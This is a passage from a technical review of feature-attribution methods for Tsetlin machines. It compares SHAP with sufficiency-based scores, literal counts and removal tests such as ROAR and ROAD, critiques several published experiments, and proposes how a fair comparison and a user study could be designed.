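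For a Tsetlin machine, we could estimate the scores by sampling random orders of the features and using a solver to test whether the features fixed so far guarantee the prediction. Since fixing more features never removes a guarantee, a binary search can find the feature that completes it. With 784 pixels, this takes about ten tests per order. By a standard bound, we need about 18,400 orders to estimate one pixel's score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. At one second per test, one image would take about two days. An irrelevant pixel would get exactly zero even with a small sample, because it never completes a guarantee.

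### How far the repaired rankings differ from SHAP's

Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid the slow tests by checking only a sample of inputs. Their program, nuSHAP, counts a set of features as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the original on those features gets the same prediction. Each check takes time proportional to the number of samples times the number of features.

They compared nuSHAP with the SHAP tool on 11 datasets, giving nuSHAP the samples the tool had drawn. They explained 50 predictions per dataset, or 20 for the handwritten digits in MNIST. They compared rankings using rank-biased overlap, which measures how many features two rankings share at the top. Half the weight goes to agreement on the first feature, a quarter to the share of features in common among the first two, and so on up to the first five. The table ranks SHAP scores by absolute value, which is fairer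 because nuSHAP's scores are never negative.

| Dataset | Features | Average overlap | SHAP tool, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| corral | 6 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| dna | 180 | 0.43 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| adult | 14 | 0.31 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| connect_4 | 42 | 0.19 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| spectf | 44 | 0.19 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
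| clean1 | 166 | 0.17 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.08 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.06 at most | 281.3 | 48.9 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two sets of scores, which is fair for MNIST and coil2000 but not for iris or mux6. They also find it surprising that the overlap never reaches 1, but it can't if the calculation simply stops after five places. The weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 add up to 0.97, which is also the highest overlap they report.

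The measure is also sensitive to small differences at the top of the rankings. Two rankings that differ only in the order of their first two features have an overlap of 0.47. Sufficiency-based scores often tie, as they do for Applicant 1's income and guarantor, and sampling error then determines which feature comes first.

A more serious problem is that the guarantees hold only within the sample. For the lender who looks only at income, suppose every sampled person has either both income and a guarantor or neither. Everyone in this sample with a guarantor is approved, so nuSHAP's method gives income and the guarantor 1/2 each. Interventional SHAP correctly gives the guarantor zero, because the lender ignores guarantors. With many features, such coincidences are hard to avoid. The MNIST comparison used about 2,900 samples per image, a tiny fraction of the possible images, so many sets of pixels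 will seem sufficient only because no sampled image is a counterexample. A low overlap may therefore reflect errors in nuSHAP's scores as well as in SHAP's.

The SHAP tool makes errors apart from any problem with the value function. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared the tool with exact SHAP scores for their six decision trees, it ranked the features correctly for only 3.5% of the 3,200 inputs. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), 47% of the features that the tool marked as relevant had no connection to the network's hidden layer, so their exact interventional scores would be zero.

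The mux6 and corral datasets give the clearest comparison of the two definitions. Each has six Boolean features, so there are only 64 possible inputs. The samples contained nearly all of them, which made nuSHAP's guarantees almost exact. Marques-Silva and colleagues also ran the SHAP tool in exact mode on both datasets instead of using its sampling methods. The average overlaps of 0.69 and 0.50 therefore mostly reflect the different value functions and the handling of ties.

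## Experiments comparing rule scores with SHAP

The nuSHAP experiments compared two scores for the same model. When Blakely and Granmo introduced their literal counts in 2020, they compared counts from a Tsetlin machine with SHAP scores from a different model. Later studies have applied SHAP to Tsetlin machines directly, but none of the studies described below measures how closely the SHAP scores agree with the counts.

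### Breast cancer data

Blakely and Granmo used the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, which describes 569 tumours by 30 measurements of their cells, such as perimeter and texture. Measurement names ending in "worst" refer to the largest values in a sample. They trained integer-weighted Tsetlin machines and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted decision trees, ten times each on a random 70% of the tumours. The Tsetlin machines averaged 95.19% accuracy and XGBoost 95.45%, a difference of less than half a tumour in a test set of about 171.

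They then compare a SHAP chart for XGBoost with a chart of literal counts for the Tsetlin machine. For SHAP, they list perimeter_worst, concave points_mean, concave points_worst, texture_worst and area_se as the most important features. For the counts, they list the same features without perimeter_worst, followed by concavity_worst. They conclude that nearly all of the top ten features have similar relative strength in both charts.

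They judged this by eye and didn't calculate a rank correlation. The paper also describes two different charts of counts as showing the benign class, so it's unclear which class the comparison concerns. The larger problem is that the two scores explain different models. If a few measurements predict cancer well, any accurate model will use them and almost any sensible score will rank them highly, so agreement is weak evidence that literal counts measure the same thing as SHAP. Disagreement would be just as hard to interpret, since the difference between the models could cause it.

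The high rank of perimeter_worst may be such a case. A cell's perimeter and area are closely related, so a model can often use either. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), the first tree in a boosted model picks one such feature and removes part of its signal from the errors that later trees are trained to correct. Over many trees, importance concentrates on the feature picked first. A different random seed can reverse the features' ranking with little effect on accuracy. This could explain why SHAP put perimeter_worst at the top, but we would need SHAP scores for the Tsetlin machine itself to find out.

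The accuracies are also out of date. In tests by Thambawita and colleagues, a machine with 800 clauses averaged 97.4% accuracy over 100 random splits of the same data, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

### Fraud, reoffending and house prices

In their other checks, Blakely and Granmo compare the machine's important features and ranges with common sense and with neural additive models, which learn a separate curve for each feature. These checks don't involve SHAP.

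The fraud dataset has 284,807 card payments, of which 492 are fraudulent. Most of its features are anonymous, so only the time and amount could be checked for meaning. No range of times favoured either class, which matches the neural additive model's flat curve for time. The influential amounts were about 0 to 50 for legitimate payments and 0 to 25 for fraud. These ranges come from the formula with the reversed endpoints, so it's hard to say how much the agreement means.

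The machine's AUC was 0.990, compared with 0.981 for XGBoost. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) But Blakely and Granmo copied the other models' results from another paper. They also say they tested on the remaining frauds, but the test set must have included legitimate payments too, because AUC can't be calculated without them.

The COMPAS dataset contains criminal records and other details of defendants in Florida. After removing race from the features, Blakely and Granmo found that the severity of the charge had the highest count and that importance was spread more evenly over the rest. The AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.681. They call this loss of performance slight, but the weakest model they compared it with, a decision tree that could use race, had an AUC of 0.723. The more even spread of importance doesn't show that the model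 is fair, because other features can stand in for race.

For house prices in California, median income and location ranked highest, as expected. The machine's typical error was 0.572, compared with 0.532 for XGBoost and 0.492 for a neural network. These checks show that the counts are plausible, but a simple correlation between each feature and the price might well have passed the same test.

### SHAP on a Tsetlin machine

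Borgersen, Goodwin and Sharma (2022) applied SHAP to a Tsetlin machine in *A Comparison Between Tsetlin Machines and Deep Neural Networks*. Their machine recommends clothes to H&M customers. It has 400 classes, one for each item it can recommend, and 200 clauses per class. Some features describe customers and past purchases in words, such as the section of the shop. Others are latent values, which are numbers that summarize purchasing patterns.

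The SHAP scores cover a single class and only part of the data, because explaining every test case would have taken too long. Latent values had the largest effects in the Tsetlin machine, while shop sections had the largest effects in a neural network trained for the same task.

Borgersen and colleagues also counted how often each feature appeared in the positive clauses of all 400 classes. The shop section "Collaborations" came first with 331 appearances, compared with an average of 26.2. Latent values averaged 27.7 and categorical features 26.0. SHAP put latent values clearly ahead, while the counts barely distinguished them from the rest. We can't conclude that the methods disagree, because the SHAP results cover one class and the counts cover 400. Even "Collaborations" appears in fewer than 1% of the roughly 40,000 positive clauses, so it could be absent from those of the class that SHAP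 explained. Borgersen and colleagues could have compared the methods directly by counting the literals of that one class, but they didn't.

### Twenty-three ways to rank features

The most extensive study is by Halenka and colleagues, who tested 23 scoring methods on Tsetlin machines, with random scores as a control. The methods fall into several groups:

- Filters look only at the data. The chi-squared score measures how strongly a feature is associated with the label, and the variance score measures only how much the feature varies.
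- Internal scores use the clause weights or the states of the automata. They include CW-Sum, CW-Feat and TM-Weight.
- Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model performs.
- SHAP, LIME and three gradient-based methods come from research on other models. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input.

The machines had 500 clauses, and each numeric feature became ten thermometer bits. Halenka and colleagues evaluated each feature ranking by hiding or revealing the top features, removing them (a test called ROAR), or replacing them with values drawn from the data (their version of a test called ROAD). For each resulting set of features, they trained ten new machines and averaged their accuracy. They plotted accuracy against the number of features and used the area under the curve to compare methods.

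Permutation importance appeared most often among the five best methods, followed by the filters. Under ROAD, chi-squared did as well as permutation importance, and variance did slightly worse. Simple internal scores such as CW-Sum and TM-Weight often matched or beat SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods with far less computation. The best internal method was a stability score, which favours features whose weights stay steady during training.

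Halenka and colleagues also grouped the methods by the similarity of their ROAD curves. CW-Sum and CW-Feat clustered tightly, as did the filters. SHAP and LIME fell into different clusters, each with different internal scores. Halenka and colleagues suggest that SHAP and LIME emphasize different aspects of the clauses, which is possible, but similar curves don't imply similar rankings. If two features carry the same information, one method can rank the first highly and another the second, and both will produce the same curve. Small differences between curves may also be noise. The study reports no correlations between the rankings.

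Several details weaken the results:

- The abstract mentions 12 datasets, but the table of datasets lists 19.
- On two artificial datasets with two classes each, the machines had accuracies of 44% and 51%. A ranking of features means little for a model that has learned nothing.
- Eight datasets have the settings s = 3 and T = 600, although 600 wasn't among the values that the search for good settings could choose. It seems that nobody tuned those machines.
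- Counting places in the top five doesn't show how large the differences were. On a dataset of blood donors with only four features, the ROAD curves were nearly flat for every method.
- The paper doesn't specify which output SHAP explained or which value function it used.

Halenka and colleagues also drew the scores for handwritten digits as pictures and found that the internal methods gave the most readable ones. But the variance score, which uses neither the model nor the labels, traced the outlines of the digits too, so a picture can look like a digit without explaining how the machine recognizes one.

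The filters succeeded even though chi-squared gives the same ranking for every model trained on the same data and therefore can't explain what is special about any of them. If chi-squared wins a test of explanations, the test must be measuring something other than how well a ranking explains a particular model.

### What removal tests measure

The obvious way to test a ranking is to hide its top features and measure how much worse the model does, but the model may do worse simply because it has never seen inputs like the altered ones. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant colour reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so the photographs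 still contained most of the information, though the original model couldn't use it.

ROAR, which they introduced in the same paper, therefore trains new models after each removal. They repeated the training five times because results vary between runs. They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. When they deliberately ranked the uninformative features first, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones remained. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the wrong ranking look good.

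Retraining solves one problem but changes the question, because the new model isn't the one that we wanted to explain. Here is what happens to the lender's policy if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common:

| Hidden features | Best new model | Loan machine, hidden features set to 0 | Loan machine, hidden features set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Guarantor | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
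| Guarantor and collateral | 87.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% |

The test correctly identifies income as the most important feature. But once the guarantor is hidden, also hiding collateral doesn't make a retrained model less accurate. The model can approve everyone with verified income and be wrong about only one of the eight kinds of applicant, the same error as when only the guarantor is hidden. Without retraining, the result depends on the value that replaces the hidden features. Setting both guarantor and collateral to 0 makes the loan machine refuse everyone, while setting both to 1 makes it approve everyone with verified income.

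Redundant features cause a more serious error. Suppose the lender looks only at income, and every applicant has either both income and a guarantor or neither. If we hide income and train a new model, it will use the guarantor instead and be right every time. Income would then seem unimportant under ROAR, although it is the only feature the original model uses. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone, and recommend removing features in several steps to look for a sudden drop. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) proposes a recursive version, which recalculates the importance scores after each round of removal. The guarantor would then have the highest score in the new model, so it would be removed in the next round and accuracy would fall sharply.

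Thermometer bits are redundant by design, so if a test removes "at least 5", a new machine can often use "at least 4" or "at least 6" instead. Hooker and colleagues also warn that if a model selects features, one should hide the inputs it ignores before retraining, or the new model may start to use them. This warning applies directly to Tsetlin machines, but Halenka and colleagues don't mention this step.

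Negative scores can distort the results too. If we remove the features with the highest scores for each input, those with large negative scores remain, and they may be highly informative. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, show that a new model can learn from them, so a good explanation appears to have missed important features. Removing features by absolute score avoids this, but not the problem of redundancy. They prefer to keep the top features, remove the rest and see how well a new model does. The top features in a good ranking then need to contain enough information for the task, but not every copy of it. For neural networks, they also save time by retraining only the last layer, which keeps the test closer to the original model. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this was 100 times as fast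 as full retraining.

The original ROAD test does not retrain the model. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) replaces each hidden pixel with a noisy estimate based on its neighbours, so that the altered image looks more natural. With this replacement, tests with and without retraining ranked explanation methods in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were replaced first and 0.94 when the least important were. Halenka and colleagues drew replacement values from the data and trained new machines, so their version loses ROAD's advantage of testing the original model.

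Their results are therefore best read as advice on feature selection. Someone who wants to train a smaller Tsetlin machine on fewer inputs could reasonably start with chi-squared. The results don't show whether CW-Sum or SHAP better describes an existing machine. ROAR also can't evaluate the explanation of a single decision. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR measures which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not to a particular prediction.

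### Explanations checked against chemistry

Clarke and colleagues judged explanations against what chemists already know. They trained Tsetlin machines to predict whether molecules are active against five targets: the μ, δ and κ opioid receptors, and two liver enzymes that break down drugs. Each dataset has 2,294 to 3,672 molecules. In the opioid receptor datasets, 23% to 30% of the molecules are active, compared with only 1.4% and 2.2% in the enzyme datasets.

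Clarke and colleagues compared the predictive performance of Tsetlin machines of 800 clauses with that of random forests and XGBoost models of 100 trees, using 25 training and test splits for each condition. They counted a Tsetlin machine as better only if it performed significantly better than both other models, and as worse if it performed significantly worse than at least one of them. It was better in 55% of comparisons by AUC and in 50% by the share of predicted actives that were truly active.

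The machines did best when the input bits recorded chemical fragments, with 23 results better than the rivals, 12 equivalent and none worse. With numerical properties converted to thermometer bits, 15 were better, 13 equivalent and 12 worse. The fragment results add up to only 35, although there should be 40 comparisons. Clarke and colleagues also break down the same results by how they split the data, and there they count 16 worse results instead of 12. It's therefore doubtful that the fragment-based machines never did worse.

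The predictions for the μ-opioid receptor were explained with WAC scores and atom maps. For each clause that fires on a molecule, an atom map adds the clause's weight to the atoms of the fragments that the clause requires. The maps of the three top-ranked test molecules matched several details of crystal structures that show how morphine, fentanyl and two other drugs bind to the receptor. A nitrogen group that anchors known opioids to the receptor had a positive effect in two of the maps and a high WAC score over the whole test set. Chlorine atoms in the third molecule had a slightly negative effect, and a related drug with chlorine is known to bind less strongly than some others.

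Carboxylate groups also had high WAC scores, but they match no direct interaction in the crystal structures. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these groups may act indirectly, or that their scores reflect an undiscovered interaction. This makes the comparison with the crystal structures hard to fail, because a mismatch is treated as a new hypothesis and not as evidence against the scores. Common fragments can also have high WAC scores because they occur in many molecules. Clarke and colleagues note that such explanations have no ground truth to be checked against and describe the model's predictions, not the underlying biology.

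A stronger test would compare pairs of molecules that differ in only one fragment. Adding a high-scoring fragment should raise the vote sum if the scores describe the model accurately, and should also raise the measured activity if they reflect the chemistry. It would also help to have chemists rate the maps without knowing which ones came from a model trained on shuffled labels.

Clarke and colleagues do not compare WAC scores with SHAP experimentally, and they leave comparisons with other methods to future work. They say that WAC scores resemble SHAP and LIME scores in form and avoid the biases of a separate explanation method.

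### Comparisons within one model

Researchers outside the Tsetlin machine literature have compared other scores with SHAP more directly. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, who proposed formal feature attribution, tested it in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023). They trained boosted trees on 11 datasets and calculated the exact share of sufficient reasons that contain each feature. They then explained the same predictions with SHAP and LIME and compared the feature rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

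For SHAP, the average tau ranged from −0.39 on a lending dataset to 0.27 on another credit dataset. For LIME, it ranged from −0.36 to 0.22. SHAP agreed better with the formal scores on small images of digits, with a tau of 0.47 to 0.48. Each comparison used the same model for both methods, so the model can't explain the disagreement. The study treats the formal scores as correct and calls the distance from them an error. But SHAP measures something different, so a low tau shows only that the two rankings differ.

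Scores with more similar definitions agree more closely. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compares its importance scores with SHAP within the same class of models on five datasets. The lowest Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.76.

### A fair test for Tsetlin machine scores

A fair comparison between literal counts and SHAP would compute both scores from the same trained machine and use them to explain the same output. The vote sum is the natural choice, because the counts describe votes and the clause formulas give its exact SHAP scores. If the label matters more, SHAP usually has to be estimated by sampling, and the comparison should report the sampling error alongside the results.

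We also have to state the value function. Sarpong and Commey recommend using interventional scores by default for tabular data and discussing conditional scores when columns are structurally related. Thermometer bits are related in this way. One solution is to treat all the bits of a number as one player, so that they switch together from the reference input to the explained one. This avoids impossible codes and gives one score per number, which we can compare with the summed counts. The baseline formula still works if we treat all of a clause's conditions on that number as a single literal.

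The comparison needs to cover single decisions as well as the global ranking. For the loan machine with uniform inputs, the mean absolute SHAP scores for the vote sum are (1, 1/2, 1/2), twice the global literal counts of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Comparing global rankings alone would show perfect agreement and miss cases like the refused applicant (1,0,0), whose local counts are all zero although the SHAP scores are not.

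Three features are also too few for a meaningful correlation, since there are only six possible orders. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) drops a comparison because it would have relied on a rank correlation over five items. Long rankings can have a high correlation even when their top features differ. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), the SHAP rankings of different models had correlations between 0.83 and 0.98, mainly because most of the 47 features hardly mattered in any model. The most important features still differed substantially between models, although the models' accuracies were within four percentage points of one another. A good test would therefore report both the correlation and the overlap among the top features.

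Finally, the researchers should train the machine many times, because we can't interpret the overlap between two methods' lists without knowing how much each list changes when the same model is retrained. The freight study compared SHAP rankings for 190 pairs of training runs. It measured overlap by dividing the number of features in both top-five lists by the number in at least one. Two kinds of tree ensemble averaged 0.80 and 0.76, but a neural network averaged only 0.38, so two runs of the same network typically shared fewer than three of their top five features. By this measure, Blakely and Granmo's two lists, which share four features, score 0.67.

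Some of this instability is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also proved that when features are strongly correlated, no method can rank all of them, reflect each model faithfully and give the same ranking after every retraining. Equally good models can rely on different features, so a faithful ranking has to change with the model. Averaging over many models gives a stable ranking, with ties between interchangeable features, but it doesn't describe any single model. When comparing scoring methods, it makes more sense to measure their agreement within each model and then average the results.

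Artificial data would add cases in which the relevant features are known. Thambawita and colleagues include a standard one, in which the label is the XOR of two bits, ten other bits are irrelevant, and 40% of the training labels are wrong. Most of the software they tested reached 100% accuracy on clean test data. A score that ranks an irrelevant bit above the two that determine the label is clearly wrong. Net literal counts might make this mistake because they can cancel to zero for XOR, while SHAP scores for the machine's votes should identify both relevant bits.

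### Whether the explanations help people

None of the experiments above tested explanations with users. Abeyrathna and Hafver (2025), in *Increasing Confidence in AI Models by Explaining Uncertainty in Predictions*, suggest that decision-makers would benefit from seeing the reasons for a prediction together with the reasons for its uncertainty, but they didn't test this with users either. They trained an ordinary and a probabilistic Tsetlin machine on the bankruptcy data, using the same feedback for both. The ordinary machine's rules predicted bankruptcy only for companies with negative competitiveness. The probabilistic machine usually predicted it for those with average competitiveness too, although 52 of those 56 companies hadn't gone bankrupt. A user who saw both explanations might trust the wrong one, so the suggestion needs testing.

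A useful study would give people a task with a correct answer. We could show one group Applicant 2's SHAP scores for the label, (11/24, 2/24, 2/24), and another group the sufficient reasons, {a,b} and {a,c}, then ask both groups whether the applicant would still get the loan without collateral, and whether income or collateral raises the average chance of approval more. Participants could answer the first question from the sufficient reasons and the second from the scores, so a study that asked only one of them would favour one format.
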